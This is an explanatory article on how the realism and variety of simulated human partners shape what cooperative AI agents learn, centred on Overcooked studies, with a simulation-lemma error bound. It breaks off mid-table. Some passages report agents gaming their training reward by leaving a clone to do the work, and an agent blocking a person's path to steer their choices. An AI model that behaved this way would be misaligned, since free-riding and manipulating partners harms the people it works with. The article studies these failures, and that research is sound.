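# How the realism of simulated human partners affects the cooperation AI agents learn

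## What a simulated partner is and how its errors reach the trained agent

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to reach a goal. Many agents work with people, for example by playing a game with a teammate, taking a customer's booking or editing a student's essay. Learning to do this well takes far more practice with a partner than people can usually supply, so developers replace the person with a program, called a simulated partner, during training, testing or both. A simulated partner that plays the customer of a booking system, the user of a chat assistant or the audience of a recommender is usually called a simulated user.

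An agent trained with a simulated partner may pick up habits that suit the program but fail with people. The most important things it learns are helpfulness and deference. Helpfulness is how far the agent advances what the person actually wants, which can differ from how highly the person rates it. Deference is leaving a decision to the person, or yielding when the person acts, corrects or objects. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some want high-fidelity simulated partners, which behave and react to the agent as real people would in the same situations. Others suspect that variety matters more than accuracy, and that an agent that has coped with enough different artificial partners will cope with people too.

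### Why programs stand in for people

The most obvious reason to simulate human partners is that training takes more play than people are likely to provide. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied a two-player cooking game. For each kitchen layout, they collected about 16 games between people, some 18,000 time steps in total. One of their training methods ran for 5 to 11 million steps per agent, roughly 300 to 600 times as much play. Few people would play that much, and much of it would be unpleasant because an agent acts more or less at random when it starts learning.

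Simulation also spares people the risks of talking to a half-trained model, as Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. It helps with testing too, because comparisons that rely on freshly recruited users are expensive and hard to repeat, as Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*.

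Simulated partners differ in how closely they are based on human behavior. The easiest to produce is a copy of the agent itself. In self-play, the agent practices with its own copies, which all improve together, and no recordings of human play are needed. Self-play and related methods produced champion-level programs for Go and the video game Dota. In cooperative games, the copies can also settle on private conventions. Agents playing Hanabi, a cooperative card game, came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human newcomer would guess.

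Behavior cloning uses supervised learning to train a model on recordings of people. The model learns to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation, and developers then let it play. The clone tends to be good in situations that appear often in the recordings, but unreliable in those that rarely appear.

Programmers long wrote the simulated users for dialogue systems by hand. A rule-based user has a goal, such as finding a cheap restaurant in the city center, and rules for which detail to give when the system asks. It is consistent and easy to inspect, but it can only do what its programmers thought of.

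Language models made simulated partners quicker to build. A role-played user is a general model prompted to act as a user. The prompt that Suh and colleagues used contains the line "You are role-playing as a human USER" and an instruction to avoid too much detail. This method needs no human data, which helps explain why it is now the most common choice. A learned user takes more work because developers train a model further on messages that real users wrote, so that it produces the user's side of a conversation. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between people and OpenAI's chat models. Developers can also train a single agent with a partner population, which is a group of many partners of one or several kinds.

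### The partner as part of the environment

Most of the agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning, without being shown the right actions. At each step, the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The situation then changes and the agent acts again. It chooses actions using its policy, usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. The network's settings are arbitrary at first, and some runs happen to collect more reward than others. The training algorithm adjusts the network to make the actions in the higher-reward runs more likely. Over millions of steps, this raises the expected return, which is the average total reward per run.

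The standard mathematical description has four main parts: the possible states, the possible actions, the reward, and the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. It does not represent a partner separately. In the cooking game, the kitchen changes partly because soup cooks and partly because the other cook moves, and the algorithm handles both as transitions. Carroll and colleagues treated their human clone's choices as "part of the dynamics" and trained their agent as if it were alone. In a conversation, the agent next sees the user's reply, so the user effectively determines all the transitions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), groups simulated users with simulated websites and computer terminals as models of how a text environment responds to an action.

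Training aims at a best response, the policy that gets the most reward with the given partner. Human behavior affects the result only to the extent that the simulated partner reproduces it. If a simulated customer accepts any answer, and the reward depends on the customer's acceptance, then a quick wrong answer is rewarded as much as a slow right one, and an algorithm that trains the agent to give quick wrong answers is working correctly.

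In competitive games, it often doesn't matter much if the simulated partner is a little too competent. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show why cooperation is different.

In the competitive game, the agent moves first, then the human, and whatever the agent gains the human loses. The agent assumes the human plays flawlessly, so it goes right, expecting the human to reply left and leave it with 3. The human mistakenly replies right, and the agent gets 7. The agent had planned for the worst possible reply, so any other reply could only help it, and overestimating the human's skill did not leave it with less than it expected.

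In the cooperative game, both players receive the same payoff. The agent again assumes a flawless partner and goes left, expecting the human to choose the reply worth 8 to both. The human errs again, and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game. This time the agent had planned on the reply that was best for both players, so any other reply could only lower its payoff.

The agent's best response depends on how often the human errs. If the human errs with probability p, going left yields 8 − 7p on average. Suppose we add to the original example a cautious move that yields 4 whatever the human does. Going left is better against a partner that never errs, but against a person who errs 60% of the time it yields 3.8, so the cautious move is better. An agent that practised only with copies of itself cannot discover this, because its copies never err. A simulated partner clumsier than real people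 would cause the opposite error, teaching the agent to hedge when it ought to trust them.

### How a small mismatch grows over a conversation

The small games last two moves. Most real interactions last longer, and an odd reply early on can send everything after it down a different path. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, put a ceiling on the damage for conversations with a simulated user. With the same mismatch at every turn, their result reads:

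|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R · δ · H(H + 1)/2

Here H is the number of turns in the conversation. J_real is the total reward an agent can expect with real users, and J_sim is what the same agent can expect with the simulated user. R is the largest absolute value that the reward for one turn can have. The mismatch δ measures how differently real and simulated users reply to the same conversation so far, including the agent's latest message. Each possible reply has one probability of coming from a real user and another of coming from the simulated user. δ is the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities, averaged over the conversations the agent has with real users. It is 0 if the probabilities always match and 2 if the two users never have a possible reply in common. Since H(H + 1)/2 is about half of H², the possible error is on the order of H²δ.

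The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that conversations start the same way with both kinds of user, and that the agent's policy stays fixed during the comparison.

1. Before the first reply, there is no difference between conversations with real and simulated users. After it, the two sets of possible conversations differ by at most δ.
2. Whatever difference exists after one turn carries over into the next. Running both sets of conversations through the same user cannot widen it, but the simulated user's next reply brings a fresh mismatch of up to δ. After two turns the difference is at most 2δ, after three at most 3δ, and so on.
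3. The error in the expected reward for a turn is at most R times the difference that has built up by then. Adding the turns gives R · δ · (1 + 2 + … + H), and that sum is H(H + 1)/2.

One factor of H arises because the reward can be wrong on any of the H turns, and the other because the mismatch accumulates over the turns before each reward. If the mismatch varies from turn to turn, early errors matter most, because an error can affect the reward on its own turn and on every later turn. An error on the first turn can therefore affect all H rewards.

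*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces results of this kind to the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002 for agents learning from an imperfect model of their surroundings. In that lemma, the error already grows with the square of the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that count. The newer theorem applies the same reasoning to a simulated user.

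*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows how close the damage can come to the ceiling, using a worst case for the older lemma with two states. One state gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives none. In one version of the world, the agent stays in the rewarding state forever. In the other, it leaves with probability δ/2 at each step and never returns. The paper's setting discounts later rewards, but the example carries over to a conversation of fixed length. Suppose the simulated user always stays, while a real user has a 1% chance of leaving for good after each of the agent's messages. Each turn gives a reward of 1 if the user is still there. The mismatch is then at most 0.02.

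| Turns | Expected reward with the simulated user | Ceiling on the error (R = 1, δ = 0.02) | Actual error in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.1 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 100 | 101 | 37.2 |

Going from 10 turns to 20 nearly quadruples the error, so in short conversations the error does grow roughly with the square of the number of turns. At 100 turns, the standard upper bound on the error exceeds the total reward available, which makes it useless. Lobel and Parr explain that the standard argument adds newly misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. A user can leave only once, so the true error levels off.

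The bound limits how large the error can be, but the actual error may be zero. A simulated user who never makes a spelling mistake has a large δ, since almost none of its messages match real ones letter for letter, yet this may not hurt the agent's performance at all. The bound also covers only the difference in one fixed agent's performance between simulated and real users, whereas a developer wants to know how much worse the agent trained in simulation will be than the best one for people. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the bound, because the best agent for people may look worse in simulation than it is, and the trained agent may look better than it is. For that to hold, the mismatch must be small in the conversations of both agents. Measuring δ with an earlier agent gives no guarantee about the one that further training produces, which may lead users into quite different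 conversations.

Wang and colleagues prove that a small δ is enough to keep the gap small. They do not prove that it is necessary, although they call reducing δ "a theoretical prerequisite for robust interactive learning", and their experiments cannot settle the question because they used a larger language model in place of people. The argument for using varied partners therefore still holds. Carroll and colleagues had already suggested a population made up of several models of human play, which "need not even be accurate" individually, provided that together they cover what people might do.

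### What "realistic" can mean

A simulated partner may be called realistic for its average behavior, the variety of people it covers, or how it reacts to the agent. It can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

The easiest check is to compare averages, such as how often simulated and real users complain or how long their messages are. Many simulators fail even this. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers, who gave all the relevant information at once and never lost patience. But matching the averages would not have been enough. Zhou and colleagues planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, including pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work and favoring one agent over its rivals. They then applied the evaluation methods of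 four earlier studies to see whether the scores fell. No method detected more than six of the faults, none detected the favoritism, and some overall scores were higher when users were instructed to accept broken work. Zhou and colleagues' own method detects all ten, though they designed it with such faults in view. It scores group patterns, individual sessions and the resulting ranking of agents separately, and none of the six simulators they tried came first on all three.

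A simulator can match real users on average but lack their variety. If half the users of a writing assistant send three words at a time and the other half send whole pages, a simulated user who always sends a paragraph might have the right average length and resemble none of them. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) say a simulator has low precision if it behaves in ways that real users rarely do, and low recall if it leaves out things that real users do. To measure both, they had a language model describe the user's behavior in each conversation, sorted the descriptions into 500 groups, and compared how real and simulated conversations were spread over the groups. Their measure is 0 when the two spreads are identical. On coding tasks, two sets of real users with similar goals scored 0.028, while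 the best of 24 simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246. The gaps were generally wider on writing tasks. Combining two simulators with different habits came closer to real users than either did alone. That is encouraging for people who favor mixed populations, but the result is about the simulators' behavior and doesn't show whether an agent trained on the mixture would serve people better.

Simulated partners can also react differently from real people. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared real users' next messages with simulated ones in WildChat conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulated user built on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its pushback depended instead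 on whether the assistant was right. In 10 of 20 conversations checked by a language model, the assistant agreed with a belief the simulated user was supposed to hold, and the simulated user then corrected that belief. An agent practising with this partner would meet resistance mainly when the agent was wrong, and would learn little about people who hold on to a mistaken view.

Not all simulators have this fault. One built on Claude Opus 5.5 responded to disagreement about as strongly as people do, or somewhat more strongly, but it pushed back far too often overall. It did so 43.4% of the time after challenges and 23.6% after endorsements. So a simulator can match people in how often it pushes back but not in how strongly it responds to disagreement, or the reverse. Huang's comparison is observational, and language models did the labeling, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the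 contrast between simulators.

The way an agent replies can also change how well a simulated user performs. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same simulated user completed 62.8% of its workflows with an assistant that reported only success or failure, and 92.8% with one that repeated the details of what it had just tried. The repeated details served as the simulated user's memory. A fidelity score measured with a single assistant can therefore be misleading, and training makes this problem worse because it changes the assistant.

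The H²δ bound depends on reaction, because the mismatch δ compares replies to the same conversation, including the agent's latest message. If δ were zero, averages and variety would also be correct, at least for that agent, but correct averages do not limit δ. *UserArena* (2026), a benchmark for simulated shoppers, comes close to measuring δ directly. It places the simulator in the exact state that a real shopper was in and compares their next decisions. In a separate test, it lets the simulator shop freely and checks whether whole sessions look like real ones.

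### Testing the trained agent

These measures all concern the partner, but developers ultimately care about the agent, especially its transfer gap. This is the difference between the agent's results with its training partner and its results with real people. Developers commonly look for this gap in three ways, and the cheaper ones don't involve real people.

A human proxy is a model of human behavior that researchers keep out of training and use only as a test partner. Carroll and colleagues divided their recorded games into two halves, cloned one model from each, then trained agents with one and tested them with the other. The test takes almost no effort to repeat, but it can make an agent look better than it is with people. Two clones made by the same method from the same sort of games are probably more alike than either is like a person, as the researchers acknowledge. The test can also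 make an agent look worse, because the clones kept to fixed habits, while real players learned during a game to work around the agent's quirks.

A cross-simulator test pairs an agent with simulated partners it did not meet in training. Suh and colleagues paired each trained assistant with each simulated user. Scores are comparable only between assistants facing the same user, since a cooperative user raises every assistant's score. An assistant that does well with its own training partner but scores lower than other assistants with the other users has probably learned that partner's peculiarities. A good result is harder to interpret. Mehri and colleagues found that most of their 24 simulators behaved much like one another, so an assistant could do well with several of them and still fail with people, whose behavior none of the simulators covers. Li and colleagues raise the related complaint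 that researchers often judge the fidelity of simulated users against other simulated users or by a language model's scores, so an improvement may reflect agreement with the evaluator.

A human study has real people interact with the trained agent and is the only one of these tests that observes the transfer gap itself. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people and gave each of them a single agent to play with. Suh and colleagues had 283 participants write with two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns and choose the better response at every turn, which measures preference directly but helpfulness only indirectly. Such studies are expensive, usually short, and limited to tasks that strangers can do on request. Participants also do not always cooperate. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games from their main analysis, many of them because the players had obstructed the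 agent, apparently to see where it would fail.

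## Overcooked: training with a partner copied from human play

Carroll and colleagues built their cooking game, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, because existing test games made coordination too easy. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use it to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners. The original experiment tested whether an agent cooperates better with people if it practices with a copy of human play instead of a copy of itself.

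### Five kitchens

Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. At each time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them, such as by taking an onion or putting it in a pot. Three onions in a pot turn into soup after 20 time steps. One cook then has to fetch a plate, fill it and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points, no matter who did the work. Early in training, the researchers also gave the agents small rewards for useful steps such as filling a pot, then phased these out.

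The five kitchens pose different problems. The last two columns of the table describe the human data and the clones made from it.

| Kitchen | What makes it hard | Human games kept | How the clones did when paired with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily collide | 16 | Mostly like an average person |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others | 17 | Mostly like an average person |
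| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to travel between opposite corners without blocking each other | 16 | Mostly like an average person |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | 12 | Much worse |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them around, which is not obvious | 15 | Much worse |

### Making the clones

The human players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and played in pairs for about 1,200 time steps per kitchen. Carroll and colleagues threw out games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone. In Cramped Room, the cut-off was 220 points, or 11 soups. They split the remaining games at random between two networks, one to become the training partner and the other the human proxy.

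Because there were so few games to learn from, the researchers gave the networks 64 hand-picked features, such as the relative positions of the other cook and the nearest onion, instead of the whole kitchen. Some clones got stuck repeating a useless action, like walking into each other, so the researchers made any clone that stayed in one place for three steps take a random action. They also trained five versions of each clone and chose one pair by hand, making sure that the proxy scored slightly higher than the training partner, because they reasoned that real people would probably play better than their clones.

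The clones' habits stay fixed throughout a game because they have no memory and choose each action from the current situation alone.

### Three ways to train a cook

Carroll and colleagues trained separate agents for each kitchen. They trained the first by self-play and others by population-based training, in which three agents practiced with one another and the algorithm periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best, using slightly altered training settings. This might make an agent less dependent on a single partner's habits, although three agents that train together offer limited variety.

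The remaining agents practiced with the clone. In most kitchens, agents that trained from scratch with a competent clone never learned to cook well. Both cooks get the points for every soup, so an agent could collect reward while the clone did the work. The researchers solved this by starting the agents in self-play and gradually switching them to the clone. Forced Coordination did not need this step because a clone there cannot deliver anything without help.

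### Results with the human proxy

The self-play and population-based agents scored very well with partners trained the same way, but much worse with the human proxy, where they struggled even to match a plain clone of human play in the same role. Agents trained with a clone as their partner clearly outscored them with the proxy.

To find out how much the proxy's weak play lowered the self-play agents' scores, Carroll and colleagues trained a "gold standard" agent with the proxy itself. This agent scored less with the proxy than self-play agents do with each other, so the proxy's weak play does lower scores. But it scored far more with the proxy than the self-play agents did, so much of their loss came from failing to fit their partner. The clone-trained agents scored between the self-play agents and the gold standard. They fell short of the gold standard because their training clone differed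 from the proxy.

A second experiment used agents that search through possible sequences of moves instead of learning from practice. One planner worked out the best joint plan for both cooks and revised it after each step. Paired with a copy of itself, it scored even higher than the self-play agents did with their copies. Its score dropped sharply with the proxy, apparently because its plans relied on the partner moving with perfect efficiency. Another planner was given a model of its partner and searched for the best way to play with it. It did well with the proxy when that model was exact. When the model was the training clone instead, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored few or no points.

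Searching takes a lot of computation, so the researchers had made the clones and the planner deterministic, meaning they always make the same choice in the same situation. Suppose the planner waits because its model predicts that its partner will leave a doorway, but the partner stands still. The situation is the same at the next step, so both repeat their choices and stay deadlocked forever.

The learning agent coped with a mismatch between the same two clones, so the harm from an inaccurate partner depends on how the agent uses the partner as well as on how inaccurate the partner is. The learning agent had practiced with a clone that acted somewhat randomly, and Carroll and colleagues concede that this variety, rather than the clone's likeness to people, might explain the gain, though they think it unlikely. The planning results are limited because the method's computing demands restricted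 it to two kitchens and 100 time steps at a time.

### Results with people

In Carroll and colleagues' human study, each of the 60 participants played with a self-play agent, a population-based agent or a clone-trained agent. Everyone played all five kitchens in the same order, for 400 time steps each. The type of agent significantly affected the score (F(2,224) = 6.49). If the agents were equally good, a value that large would turn up in only about two in a thousand studies. After the follow-up tests were corrected for multiple comparisons, the clone-trained agent scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-based agent (p < .01). It had the highest score in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. In some cases, it also did better with a person than two people did together.

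The clone-trained agents' advantage over self-play agents is fragile, however. When the researchers put back the 41 games they had excluded, the F for the overall test fell to 4.10, and the difference between them just missed significance (p = .06). The researchers report p < .01 for the overall test, but that F with 2 and 250 degrees of freedom gives about .018. There is a case for leaving out people who spent the game getting in the agent's way, but also for keeping them in, since an agent released to the public will meet many people like that.

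Reviewers for the NeurIPS conference, which published the paper by Carroll and colleagues, raised two more problems. In the submitted version, the error bars overlapped in all but two kitchens. The kitchens also came in a fixed order, so practice in one could affect performance in the next. The order was the same for all three agents, so it should not favor any of them, but it makes differences between kitchens harder to interpret.

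The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Part of the difference may be because the researchers improved their training settings after the human study and reran only the simulations.

Carroll and colleagues speculate that the advantage depended on the quality of both the clone and the training, which would explain why it vanished in some kitchens. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a very poor model of a person, so the agent had learned to expect the wrong partner. In one starting position of Asymmetric Advantages, the clone was good but the training went badly, and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner. This pattern fits the idea that the clone's fidelity matters, but only five kitchens were tested, and the two with poor clones also demand more elaborate teamwork than the others.

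Clones can be improved without many more recordings. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) proposes starting from the network of a near-optimal agent, which self-play can produce without human data, and then training it on the human games. The clone then needs the scarce recordings only to learn how people depart from good play.

The clone apparently did not have to be very accurate to be useful in the kitchens where it could cook. It predicted real people's moves much less well than it predicted the proxy's, but far better than the self-play and population-based agents did when the researchers used them as models of a person.

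Carroll and colleagues also wondered whether self-play would work better if a single agent had to handle any kitchen, since it might then have to learn the same general habits as people. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar idea in a game where two agents must meet at the same goal. An agent trained by self-play on many arrangements coped with new goal positions. When it also had to play with unfamiliar artificial partners, it scored only about half as much as an agent that had trained with varied partners as well as varied arrangements.

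### Who leads and who gives way

The most interesting observations are about how the agents behaved. Carroll and colleagues watched games and described what they saw without counting how often it happened, and they explicitly call these observations speculation.

In Coordination Ring, a cook can go around clockwise or counterclockwise. For each part of the task, the self-play and population-based agents usually expected movement in only one direction. People had no such preference, so the agents often collided with them and kept colliding until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent sometimes led and sometimes followed. It stuck to the shorter path when carrying a plate to collect soup, even if a person was in the way, but when carrying onions to the pots, it tended to adapt to the person's route.

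So practice with a clone did not make the agent give way in general. It was rewarded only for soup, so training would favor giving way to the clone only where that led to more soup. The clone-trained agent also adapted to the situation in Asymmetric Advantages, which has two pots, and used either one depending on the circumstances. The self-play agent used only the top pot, and would stand waiting for a person to deliver the soup from it while that person was filling the bottom one.

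Some of the same researchers later tested this kind of behavior directly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check a program on specific awkward cases. In one test, the agent stands in the way of a partner carrying a soup and passes only if it moves. In another, both cooks hold the same kind of object but the partner is closer to using it, so the agent should put its own down. Other tests check whether the agent takes over when its partner stops playing.

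None of the trained agents scored above 65% on the tests. A hand-programmed planner passed 95% of the tests that involved different kinds of partner and required no memory, so the tests were not unreasonably hard. Average reward was a poor guide to test scores, since starting the training games from a wider range of situations raised the scores but lowered the reward. An agent can therefore look cooperative in ordinary play, as the clone-trained agent did in the ring, and still fail to step aside in a situation it has rarely encountered.

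### People adapt and clones do not

Carroll and colleagues guess that the gap between the agents narrowed in the human study because real players could work around an agent's quirks. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-based agents always carried a finished soup right and then down, even when a person in the top right corner was blocking the way and the other route would have worked. People could figure this out and stay clear of the corner, but the proxy could not. The clone-trained agent had fewer such quirks, so people's flexibility helped it less. If this guess is right, the scores overstate how well the self-play agents cooperate, because a pair can score well even when the person does all the adjusting.

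*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) offers some evidence on this from a rebuilt Cramped Room. McDonald and Gonzalez analyzed 23 people who each played 20 games with the same self-play agent. Over time, people took on more of the deliveries, but the team's score stayed flat, while pairs of people steadily improved. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent could do most of the job alone, which would hide any improvement in its partner. The study shows that people can adapt to an agent without raising the team's score, but it does not refute the guess about the narrower gap, because it had no clone-trained agent for comparison and people may do most of their adjusting within the first game.

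An agent trained with a clone cannot learn to use this flexibility. Suppose that on each of ten trips the agent can take a detour, which loses 2 time steps, or hold its ground, which loses 6 if the partner is in the way. A person might learn after one collision to keep the path clear, so the agent would lose 6 steps in total by holding its ground, compared with 20 by taking detours. The clone never learns, so the agent would lose 60 steps by holding its ground, and training would teach it to take the detour every time. More recordings of the same kind would not fix this if the clone still had no memory, however well it predicted the average move.

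One way around the problem is to train agents without a simulated partner. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents on recorded games between people, from which the agents learned which actions tended to lead to more reward. In some of these games, only one player knew that tomato soup was worth double, so the recordings included people responding to a partner who might try to steer them. The agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from recent moves. In one game, it blocked a person's way to the onions until the person went for tomatoes, then returned to its own work.

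With ten real people as partners, this agent outscored versions that did not estimate the partner's strategy separately. With a scripted cook that always fetched onions, all the agents scored about the same. The agent's advantage therefore seems to come from changing what people do rather than deferring to them. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong objective could steer people into doing worse.

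Researchers can also build simulated partners that adapt. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) used a version of the game with three recipes, where both cooks have to settle on the same one without talking. They first trained a set of adaptive partners by having them play with hand-designed cooks that stuck to fixed recipes, then trained the main agent with those partners. When paired with new adaptive partners, six agent designs succeeded 35% to 63% of the time if trained only with the fixed cooks, and 68% to 92% if trained with adaptive partners. In a study with 25 people, human-agent teams delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with the NestRL agent and 52.0% with another agent trained on fixed partners. The two agents also differed in design, so only the simulations isolate the effect of the training partner.

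These partners were adaptive, but they were made without any recordings of people. Whether an agent learned to take the lead depended on the partners it trained with. The partners trained with stubborn cooks learned to wait, and chose a recipe after the other cook in 85.5% of episodes. The main agent, trained with partners that waited, learned to choose first about 80% of the time.

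## Overcooked and Hanabi: training with many artificial partners

Carroll and colleagues conceded that the clone in their 2019 Overcooked experiment may have helped only because its randomness led the agent into more situations than self-play did, in which case any sufficiently erratic partner might have helped as much. They gave two reasons to doubt this explanation. Population-based training is supposed to make agents more robust, but it produced the same failures as self-play. Planners also did badly when they expected the wrong partner, even though they can work out a move from any situation.

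The first reason is rather weak, because that population had only three agents, and they all trained together. Later researchers built much larger populations and used no human data. If agents trained this way cooperate well with people, variety among partners can produce at least some of the benefit that Carroll and colleagues credited to fidelity.

### Fictitious Co-Play

The best-known method of this kind is Fictitious Co-Play. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues tested it in the same five kitchens.

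1. Train 32 agents by self-play. They differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's arbitrary starting settings. The agents never meet, so they can settle on different conventions. One might always go around the ring clockwise and another counterclockwise.
2. Save three versions of each agent: one before any training, one from when it reached half its final score, and the finished one. This gives 96 partners, ranging from useless to expert, and the weaker ones cost nothing extra to train.
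3. Freeze all the partners and train a new agent with them, drawing partners at random. The frozen partners cannot learn to suit the new agent, so it has to learn to suit them. Its network has a memory, which lets it use a partner's early moves to judge how to play the rest of the game.

Including the weaker versions mattered more than the number of seeds. With a human proxy, the agent's team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained with the finished versions alone. With the weaker versions included, four seeds gave 8.4 soups, 32 gave 10.6 and 128 gave 10.8. So the four-seed agent, which had practiced with 12 partners of mixed skill, did much better than the one that had practiced with 32 experts. This fits the rival explanation quite well, since a half-trained cook gets in the way and wastes time, much as a clone does.

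Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup than teams with any other agent (p < .001 for each comparison). One of the other agents was trained with a human clone, following the 2019 method, and it again beat the self-play agent.

People's preferences were less lopsided than the scores. They preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the clone-trained one, but the difference was barely significant (p = .047). They also preferred the clone-trained agent to one from a group of 32 agents trained together (p = .003), although the two delivered about the same amount of soup. Practice with a human clone may therefore have taught the agent something people liked that the score didn't measure.

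The agents' behavior gives some idea of why the new method worked. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spent more of its time moving than the other agents, which suggests it got stuck behind people less often. It also used both cooking pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favored one.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn to cooperate with people without any human data, but much weaker evidence that fidelity is unimportant. The clone learned from half of five recorded games per kitchen, and it was one partner compared with a population of 96. The population's variety may also have helped because some of it happened to match how people behave. People in the study often stood still, which expert self-play agents rarely do, and both the clone and the untrained partners behaved this way during training.

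### When every partner wants the same thing

The 96 partners varied in skill and habits, but all were trained to deliver as much soup as possible. Strouse and colleagues warned that their method might produce agents that are poor partners for people with other goals.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, built a kitchen where this happens. Cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are far from the pots, so onion soup scores faster. When they ran Fictitious Co-Play there, every partner in the population ended up making only onion soup, and the final agent learned to do the same. They then paired it with a partner who wanted to make tomato soup. The agent ignored the tomatoes and put onions in the same pot, which made a mixed soup worth no points.

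More seeds might not have helped much, because onion soup is the right answer to the problem that every partner was solving. Yu and colleagues instead gave the partners different problems. In their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, each partner has its own reward, which the other cook cannot see:

R_w = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_m e_m

Each e records whether an event happened at that time step, such as someone picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. Each w is a randomly chosen weight for how much the partner likes or dislikes that event. For example, a partner with a large positive weight on tomatoes will fetch them even though onions would score more.

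Each biased partner trains alongside an ordinary agent rewarded only for the real score. Many sets of weights produce nearly the same behavior, so the researchers keep a selection of partners whose event counts differ as much as possible. They fill the other half of the population with ordinary partners trained for the real score, then train the final agent with the whole mixture. The final agent is still rewarded only for the real score, but it learns to help with tomato soup because that earns the most points with a partner that keeps using tomatoes.

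Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is a best response under some hidden reward, so in principle the method could produce a partner like any person who does not adapt to the agent. But the proof doesn't provide a way to find the right reward, and it allows any reward, whereas the method uses only weighted sums of events that the designers listed.

Tests with human proxies would not have revealed the onion problem. The available proxies were built from the 2019 recordings, which contain no tomatoes, and with them the new agent scored about the same as the best earlier method in two of three kitchens. The researchers also wrote a simple program that kept putting tomatoes in the pot. With this partner, the new agent scored 278 and the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 16.

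The researchers also tested the agents with 60 volunteers, divided into five groups with one kitchen each. People first played freely and ranked the agents by how much they helped, clearly preferring the new one. They then tried to score as much as possible. In the tomato kitchen, the new agent added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times per game, while the other three agents never did. The new agent also put the wrong ingredient in a pot about half as often as the others. When people chose onions, it scored about as well as the others, so learning to go along with tomatoes had done little harm to its play with onions. Only one of the five groups played in this kitchen, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the other agents' failure to help with tomatoes and the cause of that failure are easy to see in their behavior.

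The agent defers to a person's choice of goal, even though another goal would score more if both cooks pursued it. The earlier kitchens could hardly test this kind of deference. The agent can learn it only if some of its training partners stick to their own choice of goal.

### Sampling new partners from a model of play

A population is still finite, and a person may play in a way that falls between its members. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, turned the population into a continuous range of partners. Their method, GAMMA, starts with recorded games from artificial partners, people or both.

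One network, the encoder, compresses a stretch of a player's game into 16 numbers that summarize the style of play. A second network, the decoder, predicts the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. The two train together, with a penalty that keeps the summaries close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. Developers can then draw 16 new numbers from that distribution and give them to the decoder, which will play as a cook that was never in the recordings. The main agent trains with a new partner of this kind in every game.

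The same model can make good use of a small amount of human data. Liang and colleagues encoded the human games as summaries, averaged them, and drew new partners from around that average instead of from the whole range. They also trained the decoder further on the human games. The model learned how cooks play in general from the artificial games and which kinds of play to concentrate on from the human ones.

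Eighty people tested nine agents in the two hardest kitchens, Counter Circuit and a new version of it with both onions and tomatoes. The comparison included Fictitious Co-Play and two other ways to build a population. MEP gives the partners a bonus for behaving unpredictably as a group. CoMeDi looks for partners that score badly with one another, a sign that their conventions differ. The table gives average scores with people.

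| Where the training partners came from | Counter Circuit | Onion and tomato kitchen |
|---|---|---|
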